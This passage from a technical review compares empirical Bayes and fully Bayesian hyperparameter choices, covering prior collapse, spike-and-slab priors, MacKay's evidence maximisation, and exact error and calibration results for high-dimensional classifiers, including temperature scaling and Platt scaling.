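The empirical Bayes posterior can also be inconsistent. Petrone and colleagues adapt an old example by Bahadur in which the parameter is a positive whole number and the maximum-likelihood estimate diverges to infinity whatever the true value is. The posterior is consistent under any fixed proper prior that gives the true value positive probability. But if the family of priors includes, for each positive whole number, a prior concentrated on that number, the marginal likelihood is highest for the prior concentrated on the maximum-likelihood estimate, so the empirical Bayes posterior also diverges to infinity.

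### When the prior can collapse

The second condition of the theorem fails when the prior can shrink to a single point at the true parameters, because its density there is then unlimited. Petrone and colleagues show this with one unknown mean θ and a N(m, τ²) prior:

- If the analyst fixes τ² and estimates m, the posterior is regular.
- If the analyst fixes m and estimates τ², the estimate can be exactly zero. When m happens to equal the true mean, this occurs in 68% of samples, however large they are. When m is wrong, the probability tends to zero.
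- If the analyst estimates both, the estimate of τ² is always zero and the posterior is a point at the sample mean.

In the last case, the empirical Bayes classifier becomes an unpenalised point-estimate classifier. The same happens with any family of single-peaked priors whose centre and spread are both free. It doesn't happen when many different weights share a centre and spread, because no single point can match them all. Petrone and colleagues advise against maximising over scale hyperparameters unless the analyst wants strong shrinkage.

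Their regression example has k weights and a prior covariance equal to g times that of the least-squares estimates. The estimate of g is max(F − 1, 0), where F is the usual F-statistic for testing whether all the weights are zero. If they are all zero and k = 10, the estimate of g is zero in about 56% of large samples. In those samples, the posterior that uses the estimate is as far as possible from the one that averages over g, because the first puts all its probability on a point to which the second gives none. Their predictions barely differ, though, since both posteriors put the weights at or very near zero.

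The posteriors can also merge for each parameter but not for all the parameters jointly. Scott and Berger (2010), in *Bayes and empirical-Bayes multiplicity adjustment in the variable-selection problem*, consider m unknown means drawn from N(μ, 1), each observed once with unit noise. They compare the posteriors using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only for identical distributions. As m grows, the divergence tends to zero for any single mean but to (1 − log 2)/2, about 0.15, for all the means together. The discrepancy lies in the sum of the means, the direction that matters in Lee and Deb's condition for projections in the previous section.

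### Unknown functions

Rousseau and Szabo (2015), in *Asymptotic behaviour of the empirical Bayes posteriors associated to maximum marginal likelihood*, extend the comparison to unknown functions, which have infinitely many parameters. For each λ they define a rate ε(λ) by

P(‖θ − θ₀‖ ≤ Kε(λ) | λ) = exp(−n ε(λ)²)

where K is a constant. A prior that puts more probability near the truth has a smaller ε, and its posterior closes in on the truth faster. Under general conditions, the marginal likelihood selects a λ whose rate is within a slowly growing factor of the best one in the family. The fully Bayesian posterior achieves the same rate if the prior on λ gives enough probability to good values. Rousseau and Szabo leave open whether the two posteriors merge, so equal rates do not guarantee equal probabilities at any sample size.

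Neither estimating a hyperparameter nor averaging over it corrects for a poor family of priors. Suppose the j-th coefficient of the function has prior variance τ² j^(−2α−1), where α controls smoothness, and the analyst fixes α and estimates τ. If the true smoothness β exceeds α + 1/2, the error is of order n^(−(2α+1)/(4α+4)) instead of the optimal n^(−β/(2β+1)). For α = 1, β = 3 and a million observations, these are 0.0056 and 0.0027, up to unknown constants. Averaging over τ gives the same slow rate. Estimating or averaging over α instead of τ removes the problem. Rousseau and Szabo's worked examples cover regression, density estimation and a signal in white noise, but not classification.

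### When the estimated variance is zero

The collapse at the boundary matters most when the true variance is small but positive. For the ten feature means of the worked example with A = 0.5, the estimate Â is zero whenever S is 10 or less, which happens in 24% of samples. Every score is then zero, and the classifier returns the base rate of 1/2 for every case. Its error rate in these samples is 50%, compared with about 39% for the rule that uses the true A. Averaged over all training sets, the collapse adds about 2.7 percentage points to the error rate.

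The James–Stein version of the estimate, set to zero when negative, is still zero in 13% of samples. Adding features makes zero estimates less common if the signal per feature stays the same. With 100 features, the maximum-likelihood estimate is zero in about 0.4% of samples when A = 0.5 and in about 27% when A = 0.1.

A fully Bayesian classifier never collapses completely, because its posterior for A always includes positive values. When S = 8, for example, the marginal likelihood is highest at A = 0 but falls off slowly, and under a flat prior on A half of the posterior probability lies above A = 0.49. Any continuous prior on A gives the same labels as the true value, since the score has the same sign for every positive A. But the class probabilities the classifier reports depend heavily on that prior, as the figures below show for an input with z·x = 20. These figures weight each A by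 the training data alone.

| Treatment of A | Mean of B | Probability of a positive label |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Estimated as 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Averaged, flat prior on A | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| Averaged, flat prior on B | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Averaged, flat prior on log A from 0.01 to 100 | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| Averaged, flat prior on log A from 0.000001 to 100 | 0.04 | 0.53 |

The flat prior on A comes closest here partly by luck, because it gives nearly the true shrinkage factor for S = 8. A flat prior on log A is a common default for scale parameters, but it needs a lower limit. The marginal likelihood stays positive as A approaches zero, so without a limit the posterior would have infinite mass near zero. As the analyst lowers the limit, the average approaches the collapsed answer.

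If only the predicted labels matter, replacing an estimate of zero with any small positive number works as well as averaging. To get calibrated probabilities, an analyst with ten weak features has to bring in outside information about A through the prior.

### Inclusion probabilities of exactly 0 or 1

Scott and Berger found a similar collapse in choosing which features to include in a linear regression. Each weight is nonzero with probability w, and the analyst estimates w by maximum marginal likelihood. They prove that if the model with no features has the highest marginal likelihood, by any margin, then the estimate of w is exactly 0. If the model with every feature has the highest, the estimate is exactly 1. In both cases, that model has posterior probability 1.

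The proof relies on the marginal likelihood of w being a weighted average of the individual models' marginal likelihoods. This average cannot exceed the largest of them, and it equals the largest only if all the weight is on that model, which requires w to be 0 or 1.

Suppose there are two features and the marginal likelihoods, relative to the empty model, are 0.9 for each one-feature model and 0.8 for the model with both. These data hardly distinguish the models. The marginal likelihood of the prior inclusion probability w is 1 − 0.2w, which is highest at w = 0, so the empirical Bayes posterior excludes both features with certainty. With a uniform prior on w, each feature has a posterior inclusion probability of 0.46.

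Scott and Berger also prove that the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two posteriors is infinite for any number of features and any true model. The divergence is infinite whenever the estimate is 0 or 1, so even a tiny chance of collapse makes its expected value infinite. Their simulations show how often collapse happens. With 14 features and w drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the estimate collapsed in 16% of data sets with 16 cases and almost 15% with 60 cases, so more cases did little to prevent it. The true model was empty or full in 2/15 (13%) of the data sets, so many of the collapses may have picked the right features, but even then the posterior overstated the certainty. When most true values of w were close to 0 or 1, almost half of the estimates collapsed.

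A classifier that collapses to w = 0 ignores every feature and predicts the base rate, as when Â = 0. One that collapses to w = 1 still gives useful predictions, but it shrinks irrelevant weights no more than relevant ones.

Full Bayes does not always come closer than empirical Bayes to the inclusion probabilities computed with w known. Scott and Berger fixed w at 0.1 and summed each method's errors in the 14 inclusion probabilities relative to those values. The average total was 0.36 for empirical Bayes and 0.40 for full Bayes, but the medians were 0.30 and 0.27. Full Bayes was more often the closer of the two, but its errors were larger when it was not. In a simulated data set with 100 features, ten of them relevant, a relevant feature with a weight of −0.51 had an inclusion probability of 0.52 when w was known, compared with 0.44 under empirical Bayes and 0.34 under full Bayes with a uniform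 prior.

The choice between full Bayes and empirical Bayes can matter on real data of ordinary size. In a dataset on economic growth in 30 countries, with 22 candidate features, full Bayes gave four features an inclusion probability above 1/2, and empirical Bayes gave only two. The true w is unknown, so we can't tell from this example which method is right.

### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed slabs

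The estimate of w can also cause problems when it is well away from 0 and 1. Castillo and Mismer (2018), in *Empirical Bayes analysis of spike and slab posterior distributions*, study the spike-and-slab prior for sparse means, where only s of the means are nonzero and the slab is the prior distribution of those nonzero means. Johnstone and Silverman had shown that when the analyst estimates w and the slab is a Laplace distribution, whose tails fall off exponentially, the posterior mean and median have the best possible rate of squared error. Castillo and Mismer prove that, for some sets of true means, the full posterior's average squared distance from the truth exceeds that rate by a factor that grows without limit as s becomes a smaller share of the means.

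They illustrate this with ten million means, ten of them equal to 5.3 and the rest zero:

| Slab | Squared error of posterior mean | Average squared distance of posterior from truth |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 158 | 1,110 |
| Close to Cauchy | 191 | 287 |

The average squared distance equals the squared error of the posterior mean plus the total posterior variance. The variance is therefore about 950 with the Laplace slab, six times the squared error, and about 96 with the heavy-tailed slab. Narrowing the Laplace slab to half its scale raises the average squared distance to 5,716, but raises the squared error of the posterior mean only to 172.

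A rough calculation explains the excess variance. Under the Laplace slab, only 0.5% of nonzero means lie beyond 5.3 in either direction, so ten such means suggest about 1,900 nonzero means, nearly all too small to see. The marginal likelihood is therefore higher for a large w, and the posterior puts some probability away from zero for each of the ten million means. A Cauchy slab puts 12% of nonzero means beyond 5.3, so the same ten suggest only about 80. If the nonzero means followed a Laplace distribution, it would be sensible to infer the larger number. The harm arises because the family of priors is wrong and the posterior depends on it.

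Castillo and Mismer prove that, with a Cauchy slab, the whole posterior achieves the best rate if the number of signals s is at least of order (log n)², where n is the number of means. With fewer signals there is an extra term of order (log n)³, which a small change to the estimate of w removes. Castillo and Roquain note that the slab needs heavier tails for the full posterior to converge than for the posterior median to converge.

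Full Bayes also fixes the problem with the Laplace slab, provided the prior on w is Beta(1, n + 1), under which the expected number of nonzero means is only about one. Castillo and Mismer attribute this to the prior's penalty on large w. Multiplying the marginal likelihood by the same prior before maximising should have a similar effect, so averaging is not essential.

If these means were the weights of a linear classifier, classifying by the sign of the posterior mean score would still use accurate estimates. The predicted probabilities would be less accurate, because the excess variance pulls them towards 1/2. The classifier would therefore be underconfident, whereas analysts usually worry that ignoring uncertainty in a hyperparameter will cause overconfidence.

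### MacKay's case for maximising

In the 1996 chapter *Hyperparameters: Optimize, or Integrate Out?*, MacKay compares two approximations to the fully Bayesian classifier, which averages exactly over both the weights and the hyperparameter λ. MacKay favours the first, which chooses λ by maximising the marginal likelihood and then fits a normal distribution to the weights at that λ. The второй method, which Buntine and Weigend, Strauss and colleagues, and Wolpert had proposed in the early 1990s, integrates out λ first and then finds the single most probable weight vector. MacKay's version of it then fits a normal distribution around that vector.

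In a small example, four quantities share a normal prior centred at zero, and measuring them with unit noise gives 3.2, −3.2, 2.8 and −2.8. Evidence maximisation and integrating out the hyperparameter first both estimate them as about 2.8, −2.8, 2.5 and −2.5, with error bars of 0.9. Adding four unmeasured quantities should not change these estimates, and with evidence maximisation it doesn't. When the hyperparameter is integrated out first, the estimates shrink to 0.04 or less in magnitude and the error bars to 0.11.

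This happens because the peak of a density in many dimensions can contain almost no probability. For a standard normal distribution in 1,000 dimensions, the density at the origin is about 10^217 times the density at a typical point, yet nearly all the probability lies in a thin shell far from the origin. Integrating out λ mixes wide and narrow priors, and the narrow ones dominate the density near zero. Each direction in weight space that the data do not determine makes this peak taller. A classifier with more features than cases always has such directions, so the warning applies to it.

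MacKay's positive result concerns linear models with normal noise. It uses the number of well-determined parameters,

γ = Σ eₐ/(eₐ + λ)

where the eₐ measure how much the data reveal about each independent direction of the weights. The posterior standard deviation of log λ is about √(2/γ) when most directions are either well determined or hardly determined at all. Given a single sharp peak, MacKay proves that plugging in λ̂ shifts the mean and spread of almost any predicted score by only about 1/√γ of its standard deviation. The exception is an input whose features line up with the fitted weights, for which the spread is too small. MacKay supplies a correction for it. In a classifier, such inputs have the most extreme scores for their length, so any resulting overconfidence falls on the strongest predictions.

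MacKay suggests that γ of about 3 is often enough. The example with ten features and A = 0.5 has γ = 10/3 at the true value of A, but the estimate of A is still zero in 24% of samples. An analyst can detect this failure because γ computed at the estimate is then also zero. MacKay acknowledges that the marginal likelihood may have no maximum at finite λ when the signal is weak. In that case, he advises keeping λ as an explicit variable and integrating over it last, which is the fully Bayesian calculation.

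With stronger signals, the lower limit on a flat prior for log A stops mattering. MacKay cites Gull's observation that the limit would often need a "bizarre magnitude" to matter. In the worked example with 100 features and S = 200, the range below the peak would have to extend to roughly A = e^(−3,000,000) to hold as much probability as the peak.

MacKay (1999) reached the same conclusion in *Comparison of Approximate Methods for Handling Hyperparameters*. Li, Mao and colleagues later gave a formal justification for MacKay's iterative hyperparameter update in *On Hyper-Parameter Estimation in Empirical Bayes*. Until then, analysts had used the update as a heuristic. A hyperparameter search fits the model at many settings and normally discards all but the best fit, although the data leave it uncertain which is best. McInerney found that averaging the predictions from all the fitted models,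 which reuses fits the search has already produced, gave better predictions on held-out data than keeping only the best one.

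## Exact error and calibration in solvable high-dimensional models

Rates and bounds don't determine how much two classifiers differ at a given sample size. Researchers can calculate this difference in a teacher–student model. They draw a true weight vector θ* (the "teacher"), generate labels from it, and train a classifier (the "student") on n labelled cases with d features. Because they know θ*, they can compare the student with the truth and with the Bayes-optimal classifier. The calculations become exact in the proportional regime, where n and d grow with n/d fixed.

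Statistical physicists have used such models for decades. In 1994 and 1995, before there were exact results for classifiers, Marion and Saad analysed evidence maximisation in Bayesian ridge regression for what they called an "unrealisable rule", a teacher that no student in the family can reproduce.

### From two overlaps to an error rate

The simplest case is the probit example from the first section. The features are independent and normal with variance 1/d, the true weights are independent standard normal, and the label is the sign of θ*·x + τξ, where ξ is standard normal noise. The true score θ*·x then has variance 1. Two numbers, called overlaps, describe a classifier with weight vector θ̂:

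m = θ̂·θ*/d and q = ‖θ̂‖²/d

For a new input, the true score and the classifier's score are jointly normal, with variances 1 and q and covariance m. The error rate depends only on this pair of scores, so two numbers replace d weights. If ψ is the angle between θ̂ and θ*, then cos ψ = m/√q and the error rate is

arccos(cos ψ / √(1 + τ²)) / π

Without noise, the error rate is ψ/π, so an angle of 30 degrees gives an error rate of 1/6. With τ = 0.5 and ten cases per dimension, the Bayes-optimal error of 0.173 corresponds to an angle of about 17 degrees. An angle of zero gives the oracle error of 0.148. The error rate does not depend on the length of θ̂.

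In the proportional limit, the overlaps stop varying from one training set to the next and solve a small system of equations. For the Bayes-optimal classifier, m equals q, because θ* has the same distribution, given the training data, as a random draw from the posterior. Two equations are then enough. The labels provide as much information about each weight as one direct measurement with noise variance 1/q̂, which gives

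q = q̂/(1 + q̂)

This is the shrinkage factor for a standard normal weight measured with that noise. The other equation sets q̂ to n/d times the average information in one label. That information depends on q, because a label is more informative about one weight when the others are better known. In the example, q̂ is about 10.8 and q is about 0.915.

Aubin, Krzakala and colleagues (2020), in *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons*, prove the corresponding equations for classifiers that minimise a convex loss with a ridge penalty. For a teacher without noise, they find that logistic regression with the best penalty comes extremely close to the Bayes-optimal error. Support vector machines do slightly worse, and ridge regression on the labels stays well above the optimum. With plenty of data, the error of well-tuned logistic regression falls in proportion to d/n, the same rate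 as the Bayes-optimal error, whereas standard bounds based on margins or Rademacher complexity give only the slower rate √(d/n).

Aubin and colleagues also use the true prior and noise model to construct a non-convex loss and penalty whose minimiser reaches the Bayes-optimal error. Predicting labels optimally in this model therefore does not require averaging over a posterior, and averaging could reduce the error rate of ordinary logistic regression only slightly.

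### Calibration from the same overlaps

The length of θ̂ matters for stated probabilities. Among inputs to which the classifier gives the score s, the true score is normal with mean (m/q)s and variance sin²ψ. With the label noise added, the actual frequency of positives is

Φ((m/q)s / √(sin²ψ + τ²))

A logistic classifier outputs σ(s), and its calibration error Δ is σ(s) minus the fraction of cases with score s that are positive. In the example with an angle of 17 degrees and τ = 0.5, a predicted probability of 0.75 is correct if the length of the weight vector, √q, is 2.7. If the vector were 20% longer, the classifier would make the same decisions, but only 71% of the cases with a predicted probability of 0.75 would be positive.

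Clarté and colleagues derive this formula and prove that logistic regression has the same calibration error whether one compares its predictions with the true probabilities or with the Bayes-optimal ones.

The spread around the average differs greatly between the two comparisons. If the logistic classifier in the example is rescaled to be calibrated, the reported error rates imply that, among inputs it assigns a probability of 0.75, the Bayes-optimal probability has a standard deviation of roughly 0.03 and the true probability has one of about 0.17. Most of the remaining uncertainty about an individual case therefore comes from the shortage of data, which no classifier could overcome.

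### Why unpenalised logistic regression is overconfident

In *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) prove that logistic regression without a penalty is overconfident at every confidence level between 0.5 and 1, even when the labels come from a logistic model, the inputs are normally distributed, and there are many more cases (n) than features (d). When d/n is small, the calibration error is approximately a positive constant times d/n.

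For true weights of length 1 and features with variance 1, the constant at level 0.75 is about 1.4. With 100 cases per feature, a predicted probability of 0.75 is therefore a little over one percentage point too high. The fitted weight vector is about 3% longer than the true one and points about 12 degrees away from it. Because part of its score is noise, it would be calibrated only if it were about 3% shorter than the true vector.

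In classical theory, where the number of features is fixed, the calibration error is of order 1/√n and is about equally likely to be positive or negative. In the proportional regime, the errors in many weights accumulate into a consistent bias. Bai and colleagues confirm the effect in simulations with 100 features and as few as four cases per feature. They also observe overconfidence when they fit a multi-class version to 25,000 images, both with the true labels and with labels generated by a logistic model.

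Whether the classifier is overconfident or underconfident depends on the curve that turns scores into probabilities. Bai and colleagues prove that any smooth, symmetric curve that is concave for positive scores leads to overconfidence when d/n is small. They also construct a curve that is convex for small positive scores and produces slight underconfidence. In their simulation, this underconfidence appears only for predicted probabilities between 0.50 and 0.51.

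In the probit model with τ = 2, a linear rule can separate the two classes in the training data perfectly when there are fewer than about 2.4 cases per dimension. The unpenalised weights then grow without limit, and the calibration error at level 0.75 reaches 0.25, so only half of the cases given a predicted probability of 0.75 are positive. With many cases per dimension, Clarté and colleagues find that the error levels off at about 0.0011 instead of falling to zero, because they fit a logistic curve to probit labels.

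A ridge penalty shrinks the weights, but the penalty strength that gives the lowest error rate may not give the best calibration. In the probit model, tuning the penalty to minimize test loss (the average negative log probability assigned to the correct label) gives nearly the same error rate as tuning it to minimize test error, and less overconfidence for most sample sizes and noise levels. Clarté and colleagues find that tuning for test loss gives more overconfidence than tuning for test error when both n/d and the noise are large, and mild underconfidence when n/d is small.

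### Noise and prior scale are one hyperparameter

An empirical Bayes classifier has to set the scale from the training data alone. In the probit model, the noise level τ and the standard deviation t of the weights are both unknown, but the distribution of the labels depends only on their ratio t/τ, because multiplying every weight and the noise by the same positive constant leaves the sign of θ·x + τξ unchanged. An analyst can therefore set τ to 1 and estimate t, or set t to 1 and estimate τ, and get the same predictions.

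The same is true in logistic regression with likelihood σ(βyθ·x) and prior variance 1/(βλ). Writing the model in terms of βθ gives a standard logistic likelihood with prior variance β/λ, so the evidence depends only on λ/β, as the first section noted. A larger λ corrects for labels that are noisier than the analyst expected.

A logistic model with additional normal noise in the score is slightly different, because the noise changes the shape of the curve. The change is tiny, however. Averaging σ over normal noise of variance v gives approximately

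σ(s/√(1 + πv/8))

For noise with standard deviation 1/2, this shrinks the scores by less than 5%. One can hardly distinguish such noise from smaller weights using the data, and the predictions are almost the same either way.

The ratio itself can be estimated in the proportional regime, even though the individual weights cannot be estimated precisely. Take two cases with inputs x and x′ and labels y and y′. In the probit model, the product yy′ has an average of approximately

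(2/π) κ (x·x′), where κ = t²/(t² + τ²)

Regressing yy′ on x·x′ over all pairs of cases therefore gives an estimate of κ. Each pair gives very little information about κ, because x·x′ is about 1/√d in size, but there are nearly n²/2 pairs. With 1,000 features, 2,000 cases and κ = 0.5, the standard error is about 0.05. With 100,000 features and the same n/d, it is about 0.005.

### Why the evidence peaks at the true hyperparameter

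Maximising the evidence uses all the information in the labels instead of just the pairs. Suppose the data come from the assumed model with hyperparameter λ*. The expected shortfall in log evidence at any other value λ is

E[log p(D | λ*) − log p(D | λ)] = Σ p(D | λ*) log [p(D | λ*) / p(D | λ)]

where the sum runs over all possible sets of training labels. The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of the data. To see that it cannot be negative, let r = p(D | λ)/p(D | λ*). The logarithm of r is at most r − 1, and the average of r under the true distribution is 1, so the average of log r is at most zero. It equals zero only if λ and λ* give the same distribution of labels.

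The expected log evidence therefore peaks at λ* for any number of cases or features, but the log evidence from a single data set may peak elsewhere. In the first section's example with feature means, suppose the true prior variance is A = 1. The expected log evidence is then lower at A = 2 by 0.036 per feature. With 10 features, the expected shortfall is 0.36, which is less than the shortfall's standard deviation of 0.75, and A = 2 has the higher evidence in about 27% of samples. With 1,000 features, the expected shortfall is 36 and the standard deviation is 7.5, so A = 2 almost never has the higher evidence.

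In a proportional-regime classifier, the same scaling should hold. The shortfall grows in proportion to d and the random variation in proportion to √d, so the peak of the evidence moves to λ*. The empirical Bayes classifier then approaches the Bayes-optimal classifier in both error rate and calibration, provided that:

- the assumed family contains the true prior and likelihood;
- the number of hyperparameters stays fixed as d grows;
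- the labels identify the hyperparameters, apart from changes that leave the predictions the same, such as scaling the weights and the noise together.

A complete proof would also have to show that the log evidence per feature stays close to its expected value over the whole range of λ. If the error in λ̂ is of order 1/√d, the regret in error rate should be only of order 1/d. The error rate reaches its minimum, the Bayes-optimal error, at the true λ, so a small error in λ̂ raises it only in proportion to the square of that error, as with the threshold in Robbins's problem.

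### A model with the wrong prior

Clarté and colleagues solve a model in which the assumed family does not contain the truth. Each input has d normal coordinates, and the labels follow a logistic model with additional normal noise of standard deviation τ₀ in the score. The classifier receives only p random features, each of which applies the error function (an S-shaped curve) to a random combination of the coordinates. The classifier is thus a neural network with one hidden layer, in which the first layer is random and training changes only the last. The number of weights p can then vary while n and d stay fixed.

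In the proportional limit, a random feature behaves like a linear combination of the coordinates plus independent noise. When the activation is the error function, the noise makes up about 9% of the feature's variance. Mathematicians have proved this "Gaussian equivalence" for random features, so error and calibration can be calculated from overlaps, as in the probit model.

The results do not all have the same standing:

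- For the point estimate and the Bayes-optimal classifier, Clarté and colleagues rely on existing proofs of the overlap equations.
- For empirical Bayes, the equations come from the replica method, a heuristic calculation from statistical physics. No complete proof was available, so they formally define the classifier as the output of a message-passing algorithm whose behaviour is proved. Researchers expect this algorithm to give the same answers as exact averaging over the posterior.
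- For the Laplace approximation, the equations depend on a conjecture about the curvature of the logistic loss. The corresponding statement is proved for squared loss, and the conjecture agrees closely with simulations in 256 dimensions.

### Three ways to choose the penalty

The main setting has two cases per input dimension (n/d = 2) and τ₀ = 1/2. The labels are so noisy that even the oracle error is about 0.332. Clarté and colleagues vary p/n and compare penalties chosen by test error, test loss and evidence:

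| Classifier and penalty | Error rate | Calibration at level 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate, penalty near zero | Peaks where the training data become separable | Very overconfident, with an error of 0.25 at the peak |
| Point estimate, lowest test error | Lowest of the practical methods | Overconfident |
| Empirical Bayes, same penalty | Differs by about 0.00001 from the row above | Overconfident |
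| Point estimate, lowest test loss | Slightly higher | Better; changes from over- to underconfident as p/n grows |
| Empirical Bayes, highest evidence | Almost the same as the row above | Very close to zero throughout |

At the penalty with the lowest test error, averaging over the posterior makes almost no difference to the error rate. If the posterior of a score is close to normal, the average probability is above 1/2 exactly when the mean score is positive. Averaging can therefore change a label only if the posterior mean of the weights points in a different direction from the posterior peak, and here the two directions are almost the same.

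The choice of λ matters more, especially for calibration. The error rate depends only on the direction of the weights, so tuning for error ignores their length. Test loss depends on both. The evidence resembles test loss, because the log evidence is a sum of log predictive probabilities:

log p(D | λ) = log p(y₁ | λ) + log p(y₂ | y₁, λ) + … + log p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, λ)

Each term of the log evidence is the log of the probability that a classifier trained on the earlier labels gives to the next one. Overconfident predictions lower this sum when they are wrong. This probably explains why maximising the evidence and minimising the test loss lead to such similar error rates. The two criteria are not identical, since the early terms measure predictions from very few cases.

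If the family of priors were correct, the same λ would give the lowest error, the lowest loss and perfect calibration for the averaged classifier. The trade-off between error and calibration among the empirical Bayes classifiers therefore arises because the family is wrong.

Tuning the penalty for test error also leaves a bump in the calibration error near the point where the training data become separable, although it removes the bump in the error rate there. The evidence-tuned classifier's calibration changes steadily with p/n, without a bump. The methods rank similarly at stated probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.95, and simulations with d = 200 agree with the calculated curves.

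These results also qualify the finding of Bai and colleagues that overconfidence grows with d/n. Their model has one weight per input dimension, so adding weights also makes the problem harder. With random features, adding weights while keeping n and d fixed can improve calibration.

### The remaining gap to the optimum

The Bayes-optimal classifier has a lower error rate than any of the practical methods, even though it uses the same random features. The formulas suggest two reasons.

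One is the shape of the prior. The ridge prior gives the weights the same variance in every direction. But when p is larger than d, the d input coordinates influence the features in only d directions. The remaining p − d directions contain only noise, and the correct prior gives their weights a variance of zero. The correct variance also differs among the other d directions, and no choice of λ can reproduce this pattern.

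The other is noise that the logistic likelihood leaves out. Part of it is τ₀, and the rest arises because the features do not determine the inputs exactly. The features miss about 57% of the variance of the true score when p = d/2 and about 8% when p = 2d. The likelihood of the Bayes-optimal classifier includes both kinds of noise.

The prior's shape is probably the more important of the two. Under the earlier approximation for normal noise, shrinking all the scores by about 6% reproduces the effect of the total noise at p = 2d almost exactly, which an analyst can do by changing λ. This also helps to explain why the evidence-tuned classifier is so well calibrated despite its incorrect likelihood. Maximising the evidence can correct the overall scale, which strongly affects calibration, but not the relative weight of different directions.

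### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling, introduced in the first section, corrects the overall scale with less computation. The analyst picks the T with the lowest loss on held-out data. This changes m to m/T and q to q/T² but does not change the angle between the estimated and true weights.

This lets the analyst treat direction and length separately. Clarté and colleagues choose the penalty that minimizes test error and then apply temperature scaling. This gives the lowest error rate of the practical methods and a calibration error of around 0.1% at level 0.75, and it removes the bump near the separability point. Starting from the loss-tuned penalty gives similar calibration. They rank evidence-tuned empirical Bayes slightly ahead when discussing the calibration curves, but call temperature scaling the best calibrated in their conclusion. The difference is too small to matter for most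 purposes. Temperature scaling requires held-out labels, while empirical Bayes requires sampling from a high-dimensional posterior.

Two calibrated classifiers can still differ in how well they rank individual cases. Clarté and colleagues measure this by the variance of the Bayes-optimal probability among inputs with the same stated probability. A small variance means that the stated probability is close to the best available one case by case. For a given stated probability, the underlying Bayes-optimal score has variance

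q_BO − m²/q

where q_BO is the overlap of the Bayes-optimal classifier. Since m²/q does not change when the weights are rescaled, this variance depends only on direction. A better direction gives a smaller variance, so the error-tuned penalty has an advantage here. After temperature scaling, its conditional variance is lower than that of the loss-tuned penalty. Before scaling, the better-calibrated methods tend to have the higher conditional variance.

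### Predictions from the Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation from the first section replaces the posterior with a normal distribution whose spread comes from the curvature of the loss at the point estimate. Averaging predictions over this distribution gives the same labels as the point estimate but always moves the probabilities towards 1/2. In the main setting, this helps when the point estimate is very overconfident, but when the analyst has tuned the penalty for test loss, the probabilities are already nearly right and averaging makes them underconfident.

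The amount of correction also depends heavily on the setting. With n/d = 10 and τ₀ = 0, the Laplace classifier is underconfident for large p/n even when the penalty is close to zero. In a third setting, with n/d = 20 and a much stronger signal, Clarté and colleagues find that it is underconfident for large p/n at every penalty they try. They conclude that the Laplace approximation does not reliably control calibration.

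A likely cause is that the logistic loss flattens for cases the classifier fits well. Each case contributes to the curvature in proportion to the slope of σ at its score, which is 0.25 at a score of 0 and 0.007 at a score of 5. When most training scores are large, the curvature at the peak is small and the fitted normal distribution becomes very wide. The true posterior is then lopsided, because the likelihood falls quickly if the weights start to misclassify the training data. Analysts also use the Laplace approximation to estimate the evidence, which raises separate problems in neural networks.

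The setting with n/d = 10 and τ₀ = 0 also shows which other findings depend on scarce data. The labels still follow a logistic model, so they are random, and the oracle error is about 0.325. With five times as much data, the error rates of the error-tuned, loss-tuned and evidence-tuned classifiers are much closer together. Loss tuning and evidence maximisation still give the best calibration before any rescaling, but the bump near the separability point is gone. Temperature scaling works well even for the unpenalised point estimate.

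### Calibration from an estimated angle

All these calculations use the true overlaps, which an analyst with real data does not know. Li and Sur (2025), in *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification*, show how to estimate the angle between the fitted and true weights from the data. They then replace the stated probability with

E[σ(cos ψ̂ × s/‖θ̂‖ + sin ψ̂ × Z)]

where Z is standard normal, ‖θ̂‖ is scaled so that s/‖θ̂‖ has variance 1, and σ can be any continuous link function. If the fitted weights are perfectly aligned with the true ones, the noise term vanishes. If they are at right angles, the score is useless and every case gets the base rate. For a probit link, the formula reduces to the actual frequency of positives given earlier for the probit model.

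Li and Sur prove that this "angular" predictor is calibrated in the proportional regime. They also prove that no other function of the same score comes closer to the true probabilities in the limit, whether measured by squared error, Kullback–Leibler divergence or any similar loss. The method does not require a prior, because the true weights can be any fixed vector, but it does require normal inputs with a known covariance matrix and a known link function. Because Li and Sur scale the true score to have variance 1, knowing the link function includes knowing the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the quantity that evidence maximisation estimates.

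They also connect their predictor to Platt scaling, which fits a multiplier and a constant to the scores on held-out data. For a probit link, Platt scaling converges to the angular predictor as the held-out set grows. Temperature scaling is Platt scaling without the constant, so the theorem helps explain its success in the random features model, where the classes are balanced and no constant is needed.

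In a simulation with 1,000 training cases and 2,000 features, Platt scaling calibrated poorly with 100 held-out cases but well with a large held-out set. The angular predictor was well calibrated with an estimated angle. It needed held-out cases only to determine whether the fitted weights pointed towards or away from the true ones, and with 100 cases this determination was wrong in 0.89% of 5,000 trials.

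On real inputs, the estimate of the angle proved unstable. Li and Sur therefore simulated the labels and gave their method the true angle, which makes the following comparison favourable to it. The figures are expected calibration errors, and the column headings give the number of held-out cases for Platt scaling:

| Source of the inputs | Uncalibrated | True angle | Platt, 100 | Platt, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
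| CIFAR-10 images | 0.124 | 0.020 | 0.056 | 0.026 |
| 20 Newsgroups texts | 0.139 | 0.025 | 0.093 | 0.068 |
| Tox21 molecules | 0.139 | 0.013 | 0.024 | 0.018 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.170 | 0.030 | 0.062 | 0.026 |
| Gene splice junctions | 0.126 | 0.021 | 0.057 | 0.056 |
| Madelon | 0.147 | 0.027 | 0.072 | 0.030 |

For the first three data sets, the classifier uses features from a pretrained neural network. Even with the true angle, the method has little or no advantage over Platt scaling with 500 held-out cases on four of the six data sets. An analyst who can spare several hundred labels therefore loses little by using Platt scaling, which doesn't require the angle or the covariance matrix of the inputs.

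## Tests on simulated data and gene expression data

Simulations and patient data show how much an estimated prior over feature means helps with, say, 50 patients and 10,000 genes. In the simulations, one can also compare the results with the error rate under a known prior.

### Independent features with normal noise

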